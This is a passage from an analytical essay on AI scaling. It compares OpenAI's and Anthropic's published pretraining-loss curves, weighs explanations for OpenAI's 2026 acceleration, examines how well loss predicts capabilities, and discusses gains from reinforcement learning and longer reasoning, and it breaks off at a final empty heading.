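The earlier line, at 0.022 a year, doesn't fit any actual period very well. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, except in the unusually large GPT-4.5. thezvi reads the chart as evidence that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Several points are also not independent. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, as expected if o1 started from the same base model. The data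 look more like a drop, a plateau and a second drop than a slow trend followed by a fast one.

A forecast depends heavily on which line it extends. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, the recent slope reaches 0.70 around April 2027 and the earlier slope in the second half of 2029.

Kaplan answered in December with Anthropic's own curve. The loss values below come from 机器之心, which dates Fable 5.2 to September, although Anthropic announced the model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

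| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

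Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The gap between the curves doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are three times better at prediction than OpenAI's.

Anthropic's loss curve has a different shape from OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview. Between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, it fell by 0.013, or about 0.022 a year, which is no faster than before. The speed-up within 2026 comes mainly from the unreleased models. If the line ends at the November internal model instead of Fable 5.2, the rate doubles to about 0.043 a year. METR left OpenAI's internal model out of its fit, and if Anthropic's are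 left out too, its curve shows little sign of a break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

Percentages remove the difference in units, but the losses were still measured on different text. From March 2023 to November 2026, the loss of Anthropic's released models fell by 24% and that of OpenAI's by 16%. OpenAI's loss did not obviously fall faster over the whole period, but unlike Anthropic's, it stayed flat for a time and then fell.

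### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments, calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw writes that OpenAI was widely understood to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, which is almost exactly where METR's lines meet. By then OpenAI also had far more hardware than its earlier training runs had used. It could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then done a few larger training runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 allow enough time for this, since outsiders estimate that a very large run takes three to four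 months. gw does not claim that this definitely happened.

Anthropic's curve supports the catch-up explanation. A company that never stalled should have no backlog to release, and Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, then sped up less than OpenAI's. METR makes a similar point about the difference between the two companies. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If 2026 was a catch-up, the decline should slow to roughly that rate once the backlog is used up, probably during 2027.

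The training mix is another candidate, because the test set consists of code. Putting more code into training will lower a model's loss on code, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. A second curve measured on ordinary prose would largely show whether the training mix is responsible, but OpenAI has not published one.

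OpenAI may also have found better data or better algorithms. The most direct evidence on how much each contributes comes from Patel and Han. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, and estimated how much compute each improvement saved. Because the training data varied, they could not compare losses, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them together accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

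The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is lower than the 2.8-fold and threefold yearly gains that the MIT group and Ord assumed. Because it is a six-year average, it does not by itself explain a sudden change in 2026.

There are good reasons to doubt that the split between data and models holds at the frontier. The largest of these runs used about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Small models have little capacity and benefit from careful filtering, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues work on models. Much of that work keeps large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Its main effect is therefore to make more compute usable, which an experiment with small models cannot detect.

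If data is the main source of gains, the supply of text matters more, because filtering can improve a fixed collection only up to a point. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend the supply, but they say they have no active reason to think it cannot.

AI systems may have done some of the research. They are well suited to choosing training data, because they can train a small model on a dataset and measure the result. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed although its training compute did not grow any faster. METR guessed that AI was the main reason, with some help from other factors in late 2025. But this finding concerns a capability index rather than loss, and Anthropic's loss curve accelerated less than OpenAI's. Pachocki says that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms,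 and he expects an avalanche of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. If he is right about the timing, most of AI's effect on loss was still to come when OpenAI's curve turned down.

The last possibility, which thezvi reports as a concern of Toby Ord's, is that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. One possible cause is the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model of unchanged ability has an 11% higher loss per token. A real improvement from 0.91 to 0.82 would then look like no improvement. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, part of the plateau could be an artefact, which would make the later break look sharper than it was. However, the tokenizer changed in 2024, so that change cannot have produced the drop in 2026.

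The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, but every model predicts the same text, so an unlucky sample shifts all the points in a similar way. Changes in training practice are harder to rule out. Kaplan lists several choices that can raise a base model's loss without harming the finished product, including how the learning rate falls at the end of training and whether the test data is formatted like the training data. If OpenAI changed one of these around the start of 2026, the curve would have moved for reasons that had little to do with prediction.

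The catch-up explanation fits the timing and the contrast with Anthropic better than the other explanations, but those could also be true, and a backlog of two years' research would consist largely of better data and algorithms.

### Plotting loss against compute

When loss falls faster from one release to the next, the developer may have increased compute faster while staying on the same curve. A better method may also have lowered loss by the same proportion at every scale, or made each doubling of compute reduce loss by a larger proportion. Only the last changes the scaling law's exponent.

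A rough calculation shows that the published figures are far from enough to decide between them. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Using the 2024 refit's compute exponent of about 0.178, the effective compute needed for that fall, counting both larger training runs and better methods, depends on the loss floor for OpenAI's code, which is unknown.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase in effective compute needed |
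|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 12 times |
| 0.60 | 35 times |
| 0.65 | 100 times |

The 2020 formula, which has no floor, implies that the drop required about 31 times as much compute. If compute grew 3.55-fold a year and algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, effective compute would have grown about 300-fold in the two and a half years between the two models. On these assumptions, the old law can account for the whole drop, and the plateau before it is more surprising. This is only a plausibility check, because the exponent comes from general text and may be lower for code, and OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute.

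According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often much less. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A frontier model of 2026 can therefore have used less than five times GPT-4's compute, whereas growth of 3.55-fold a year from March 2023 would have given about 60 times as much by mid-2026. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has come to dominate. Companies still need enormous compute, but they use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, none of which counts towards the size of a single pretraining run.

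A proper test would start with the plot Raschka requested, with training compute on the horizontal axis, but it would need more than one point per released model because nearly every release also changes the method. The developer would need to train several sizes of model with its 2024 method and several with its 2026 method, then measure the loss of every model on the same text with the same tokenizer. With both axes logarithmic and the irreducible loss subtracted, each method should give a straight line. Parallel lines would mean that the exponent had stayed the same and that methods had improved by a constant factor. A steeper line for 2026 would mean a better exponent, and a line that flattened at high compute would be the first real evidence of a break in the law. Laboratories already train series of small models to plan the large one, so they probably have most of the data.

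### The chip industry's warning signs applied to loss

The clearest of the five signs that preceded breaks in semiconductor trends is also present here: developers have departed from the recipe while the headline figure holds up. They train on far more text per parameter than the 2022 formula recommends, and Anthropic advances the frontier without much larger runs. Gains from better data could run out, as the gains from shorter steps per clock cycle did. But the sign is ambiguous, because developers also got past the limit that Kaplan and colleagues predicted in 2020 by changing the recipe.

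Effects that the scaling laws left out have also grown. Repeating training text matters more as unused text runs short, and heavy training makes models harder to compress. Both effects resemble tunnelling through the gate insulator more than thermal leakage, because researchers have measured them and found partial remedies.

Loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text. The formula already includes this floor, but a planner needs to know how close the loss is to it. For general text, the refit puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.16 above the floor, while the unrounded 2022 constants put it about 0.23 above. There is no public estimate for the text on which OpenAI and Anthropic measure their models.

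If the method stays the same, each halving of the avoidable loss takes about 49 times the compute. McCandlish's figure suggests that companies have largely avoided such increases in single training runs. Outsiders cannot tell whether the total cost of each improvement, including all the experiments behind it, has risen.

The chip industry published roadmaps for clock speed that depended on missing solutions, but no laboratory has published one for loss. The nearest thing is Pachocki's suggestion that an avalanche of advances could conceivably come in 2027, which would require discoveries that nobody has made yet. Because he presents this only as a possibility, it is a much weaker commitment than Intel's 20 GHz.

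A forecaster using this list at the end of 2025 would have found reasons to expect a slowdown, supported by a plateau of almost three years. Instead, OpenAI's trend accelerated. All five signs come from trends that slowed or stopped, and they don't help predict an acceleration. The backlog was a better clue, because OpenAI had growing amounts of hardware and two years of research that it had not yet used in its base models.

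Growth in clock speeds also accelerated in the 1990s, and Intel's projection of 20 GHz in effect assumed that this period of fastest growth would continue. Extrapolating OpenAI's recent decline of 0.156 a year risks overestimating future progress in the same way if the decline comes from a backlog. If it comes from AI systems improving pretraining, the decline could become steeper.

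## Whether lower loss predicts what models can do

Chip buyers wanted programs to run fast and used clock speed as a proxy. But if a designer doubles the clock speed and each cycle does 30% less work, programs run only 40% faster (2 × 0.7 = 1.4).

Pretraining loss is a similar proxy. People want to know whether a model can repair a program or prove a theorem, but loss measures only how well its base model predicts text. Loss tracks the average of many benchmark scores fairly well, but it is a much less reliable guide to performance on any single task. There is little evidence that forecasters can use it to predict which new abilities will appear, or when.

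### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which models below a certain scale scored near chance, while larger ones did far better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. In a task of independent steps, like the one Fogelson and colleagues used, a model that has probability p of success on each of 50 steps completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. The table shows how this probability changes as p rises smoothly. The loss per step is the negative natural logarithm of p.

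| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 0.083 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 0.062 | 54% | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 0.041 | 66% | 13% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 82% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 60.5% |

Accuracy per step rises by a tenth, while success on the 50-step task rises more than a hundredfold. The weakest of these models, tested on 100 such tasks, has about a 60% chance of failing them all. If it did, it would seem to lack the ability, and later models would seem to gain it within a generation or two.

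In this example the success rate equals e^(−50 × loss per step), so its logarithm falls linearly as the loss rises. A researcher who scored individual steps, or who ran enough attempts to measure a success rate of 0.5%, could have predicted the improvement.

This explains only some of the jumps. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the metric sometimes removes the jump, but other breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent". Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric gave partial credit.

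The choice of metric also matters less to someone who needs the whole task done. If a model goes from almost never completing the task to completing it more than half the time, that is a real change for them, regardless of how its performance on the individual steps changed. The steps of real tasks are also seldom independent. A model may correct its own mistakes, or it may misread the task at the start and get everything after that wrong. So even an accurate forecast of performance per step is not enough to predict how well the model will do on the whole task.

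### Forecasting scores from small models

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast part of GPT-4's coding performance before it finished training the model. The forecast covered HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and extrapolated from models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them, and fitted a power law to each group:

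−(average log of pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem, C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Taking the logarithm turns a sudden-looking rise into a gradual one, as in the 50-step example.

As an invented example, suppose a small model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and another model, with ten times the compute, solves it in 20%. The negative natural logarithms of these pass rates are 3.00 and 1.61, so the second is 54% of the first. If each further tenfold increase in compute reduces the value by the same ratio, the next two values are 0.86 and 0.46, which correspond to pass rates of 42% and 63%.

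OpenAI's predictions were accurate for most of the groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones. This is good evidence that a developer can forecast a score when small models already succeed some of the time. But the method extrapolates from small models' pass rates, and small models almost never solve the hardest problems, which matter most to someone worried about new abilities.

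Other researchers split the forecast into two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to a score. Lourie and colleagues explain why this became popular: scores often had a noisy relationship to model size or compute, but a more stable one to loss. Two models with the same loss tend to perform about equally well even if one is larger and the other trained on more text. That is the strongest general argument for treating loss as a measure of ability. In the best case, the second step follows a simple curve:

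score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Here a, b and c are constants fitted for each task. The loss comes from validation text, which developers keep out of training.

In 2024 Samir Gadre and colleagues tried both steps on 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the loss of two large training runs from experiments that took 300 times less compute. They also predicted those two models' average error across a set of tasks, but from experiments that took only 20 times less compute, or 15 times as much as they used to predict loss. This second forecast covered only an average, in which the irregularities of individual tasks partly cancel out.

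The same year, Meta forecast its Llama 3 models' accuracy on a single benchmark. Its researchers used loss on the benchmark's correct answers instead of loss on general text, then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly too low. But small models weren't enough to fit the curve, so the researchers also used the larger Llama 2 models that Meta had trained earlier.

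### How often single tasks follow a clean curve

Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed the 46 tasks in Gadre's data one by one. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Many of the tasks were standard benchmarks, so the irregular results were not confined to obscure tasks.

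On a multiple-choice test, a model's loss on the correct answer can fall without its accuracy improving. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and a wrong option 0.45, while a better model gives them 0.35 and 0.50. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.61 to 1.05, but both models choose the wrong option and score zero. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options.

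The relationship between loss and task scores also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and RedPajama. They plotted the models' scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against loss. When loss was measured on C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner. When it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the two sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but different curves when it was measured on code.

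Details of the experiment can also affect how well loss predicts performance on a task. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a separate study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The two teams set up the test differently, and Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices.

The 39% figure probably understates how well loss predicts task performance in current frontier models. Gadre's models were small, and a small model may score near chance on a task that a larger one handles well. A reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in Magnusson's data, but only because the models' losses were too similar. The trend was visible in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses. A sudden jump in performance also counts against predictability in this tally, even though the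 model improves. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and suggest that better measurement may overcome some of the difficulties. Still, the figure shows that researchers cannot assume a task will follow a clean curve without checking first.

### Confident mistakes at low loss

More recent work gives mathematical reasons why a lower loss need not mean more correct answers. One reason is that loss is an average over tokens, but a single token can decide whether an answer is right.

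Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied models that have to copy a string of zeros and ones. They proved that for a wide class of Transformers, if a model copies some sequence confidently and correctly at every length, it copies some other long sequences wrongly. If the model is completely certain about the first sequence, its average loss on the wrongly copied ones approaches zero as they get longer.

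Suppose a model is copying a string of 1,000 bits. It predicts the first 999 almost perfectly but gives the correct last bit a probability of only 1%, which contributes 4.6 nats. The average loss is then only about 0.005 nats per bit, even though the copy is wrong.

The researchers saw this pattern in a small model of their own and in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the losses on the two converged, but the probability of correctly producing the final 1 fell sharply. A long computer program can fail similarly, because one wrong symbol may stop it from working while barely affecting the average loss.

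Loss also depends on how confident a model is. For a set of yes-or-no questions that a model always answers with the same confidence, Veličković and colleagues give

loss = −a × ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) × ln(γ)

where a is the share of correct answers and 1 − γ is the confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.70, because it pays heavily for each confident mistake. The second model is more accurate but looks worse. At that level of confidence, it would need to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model's loss.

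The proof uses an artificial task and shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are. When the researchers compared many checkpoints from a model's training, the checkpoint with lower loss was less accurate mainly when the test data differed from the training data. That is still a concern for forecasters, because many abilities they care about involve problems unlike those in the training text.

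### OpenAI's loss values and the abilities attached to them

Pachocki links broad abilities, not just benchmark scores, to particular values on OpenAI's loss curve. According to overfeed.news's summary of his post, a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra's value is close to that, at 0.761.

Models have become more capable as their loss has fallen. Raschka notes that loss still correlates well with perceived performance in real use. But almost everything about these models changed over the same period, including reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning they do before answering. Any quantity that rose or fell steadily during those years would correlate with ability. OpenAI's 13 models do not show whether a model needs a loss of 0.76 to do original mathematics, or whether a model with a higher loss could do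 it with better training afterwards.

Models can differ in capability without differing much in loss. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

Outsiders can check the relationship using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula based on loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. Because the formula includes release date, the 90% figure doesn't show how well loss alone predicts ECI scores. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text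 or other material.

That last result makes it less worrying that OpenAI's curve uses only code. It need not contradict the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found, because those concerned single tasks, while ECI combines many. Each of Ivanov's validation sets also combined several datasets, and results on the individual datasets agreed less closely.

Capability scores tracked loss less closely in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster early in the year, so if ability depended on loss in a fixed way, scores should have risen faster too. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching speed-up in either ECI or its own capability index. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they generate while answering, so scores can change for reasons unrelated to the base model's loss.

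The index could hide some of the acceleration. ECI infers ability from benchmark scores by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. A steady rise in ECI is therefore weak evidence that underlying ability rose steadily, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to predict future scores from loss.

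Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the mapping itself. thezvi quotes him as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's vertical axis. This is the main weakness in Pachocki's case. Anyone can write "mathematics" beside 0.76 on the chart once a model at 0.76 has produced new mathematics. That label describes one company's models, and the relationship would be tested only if someone had used it to predict an ability beforehand.

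But outsiders could hardly have made such predictions before OpenAI published its loss values. OpenAI's staff could have, and the company could answer Yudkowsky by publishing any dated forecasts it has. Loss can also be informative even if people fail to predict particular abilities from it. The GPT-4 forecast shows that developers can predict success rates on a familiar kind of problem, even if they can't say when a model will first solve an unfamiliar kind.

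Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He made this forecast in advance, but it is too vague to refute, like the claims about emergence that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin criticised. OpenAI has an internal model at 0.732, about two-fifths of the way from GPT-6.2 Astra to the middle of that range. The company could make the forecast testable by listing tasks that this model fails and stating how often it expects a model at 0.69 to succeed at them, with a fixed amount of reasoning and a fixed post-training method.

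### Where the forecast is weakest

Loss predicts ability less reliably than compute predicts loss. Researchers have had to correct the constants in the formula relating compute to loss, but its general form has fitted many sets of models. No single form fits the relationship between loss and task scores, and the curve for one task can depend on the validation text or the number of answer choices.

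Lower loss best predicts average performance over many benchmarks and performance on tasks that small models already complete some of the time. It is a less reliable predictor of scores on a single multiple-choice test, and it barely helps predict when models will improve at a task if every existing model scores at chance or fails outright. Original research in mathematics was probably in that last group until recently, since there was no success rate to extrapolate from models that had never produced an important new result.

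Success on long tasks is hard to forecast even when its relationship to loss is known exactly. In the example with independent steps, the success rate is e^(−n × loss per step), where n is the number of steps. If a forecaster underestimates the loss per step by 0.01, the predicted success rate is about 11% too high on a 10-step task, 65% too high on a 50-step task and almost 150 times the true rate on a 500-step task. An error too small to notice on a chart of loss can therefore change a forecast of whether a model will be able to work unsupervised for a day.

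## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can replace pretraining gains

GPT-5.2 (December 2025) had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4 (March 2023), but OpenAI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126 to 153 over that period. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so OpenAI's 27-point gain is larger than the 20-point gap between those two models.

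Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably account for most of that gain. They are the closest AI counterpart to the multicore chips and accelerators that chipmakers turned to when clock speeds stalled. So far they have replaced a large part of the gains pretraining used to provide, but mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and they still depend on the base model.

### How ability rises while loss stays the same

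In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a trained model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a programming task with tests, and has it write many attempts. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, so more than half of such problems produce a success that training can reinforce. After many rounds, the model may solve most of them on the first try.

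Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning or longer reasoning is applied, so the published loss cannot reflect their effects. Techkoll quotes Kaplan's summary of Anthropic's experience, in which large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved results on ECI and other measures but barely changed loss.

Longer reasoning works by splitting a hard prediction into easier ones. A model that must multiply 47 by 86 immediately might assign the right answer, 4,042, a probability of 2%. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then adds them, it makes three easier predictions. With 98% accuracy on each, it gets the whole answer right 94% of the time. The model predicts text no better than before, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. Reinforcement learning makes the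 intermediate steps more useful by rewarding steps that lead to correct answers.

Pachocki describes most methods other than pretraining as "harnessing" intelligence that pretraining has already produced. This dependence on pretraining could matter for hard problems. If the model in the calculation above solved a problem in only one attempt in 10,000, it would have a 0.16% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, and training would almost never have a success to reinforce. Training would first need a better base model, or easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

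### Models with the same loss and different scores

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest case. Epoch AI puts o3 about 18 points above GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), slightly less than the 22 points in Lorica's figures. Anthropic's Sonnet models show the same pattern.

| Earlier and later model | Loss, each on its company's own data | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 0.904 and 0.902 | 128.8 and 147.1 | 18.3 |
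| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 0.904 and 0.876 | 128.8 and 137.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 and 0.279 | 130.0 and 141.8 | 11.8 |

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to improve its models by making the base model larger. The model's loss fell by 0.028, and its score rose half as much as o3's.

These pairs don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o and OpenAI could have changed other parts of its post-training. DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3 and released it less than a month later. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1. An update to V3 two months after R1 scored 137.1 while still answering without long reasoning, so better post-training alone could produce more than half of the gain.

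### Gains at a fixed loss in open-weight models

Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models, which range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, put a number on this effect. In outline, the fitted formula is

ECI = constant − b × loss + 6.9 × years

where b is the fitted effect of loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. If two models have equally good base models and one comes out a year later, the later one should score 6.9 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 to 9.0 points.

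The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, if loss alone stopped improving, the speed of progress could at most halve.

All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the 6.9 points exclude the jump from the switch to reasoning. They measure continuing improvement, which a replacement for pretraining has to provide. For a rough comparison that includes the jump, OpenAI's models gained 27 points in two and three-quarter years at nearly constant loss, or about 10 points a year.

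The release date stands in for everything other than loss that changed over time. Newer models may write longer answers, and their developers may have trained them on the output of stronger models. Ivanov's formula does not control for the number of reasoning tokens, so it cannot distinguish better training from the use of more tokens per answer. The result changed little under simple variations in method. Restricting the sample to a single laboratory could change it more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

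### The change of slope in 2024

Scores on Epoch AI's index began rising faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models have improved by 14 a year since OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take 3.3 years to close at the slower rate and 1.4 years at the faster one.

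Other ways of dividing the data give a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The rate may have increased again since then. In November 2026, Ivanov cited a newer Epoch AI figure of 16.6 points a year for the overall frontier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. It used four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, in which models have to write working machine-learning code. On the first three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started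 higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break followed by a constant rate.

Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not targeted these conditions with reinforcement learning. The test is weak evidence against a speed-up because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived.

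### Tasks that a computer cannot check

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The gains vary even among such subjects. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times as large on a mock mathematics competition as on difficult science questions. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain.

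In its November 2026 update, METR tested models on work that is harder to check. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

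Under Amdahl's law, the serial part of a program limits how much extra cores can speed it up, and a similar limit applies here. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of their working time on checkable tasks, and AI makes those tasks ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. The whole job then takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of its old time, so it is only about 3.6 times as fast. An index that mainly samples checkable tasks would make the change look much larger. However, unlike the serial part of a program, the uncheckable part of research may shrink, since developers can look for new ways to grade it.

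### One speed-up per company

The overall frontier combines several companies' results. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated them by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and the frontier reflected whichever was ahead.

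Epoch AI's scores fit this description. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's best models gained about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and between 16 and 17 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, so OpenAI's rate did not double a second time. These rates depend on a few models at the start and end of each period.

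The timing matters because METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI systems doing research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's plausible range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. nostalgebraist asks why the speed-up could not simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

nostalgebraist's explanation needs only one cause for both breaks, and nobody attributed the 2024 speed-up to coding agents, which were still too weak. It also fits OpenAI's lack of a second break, since OpenAI's researchers had capable agents by late 2025 too. But METR saw internal evidence that outsiders have not. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the organisation discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative,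 and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts, but about a year of data is too little to tell which is right. If Anthropic has made a late switch to reinforcement learning, its new rate should stay roughly constant and eventually fall as the method matures. If its models are speeding up their own development, the rate should keep rising as they improve.

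### Time horizons and the limits of measurement

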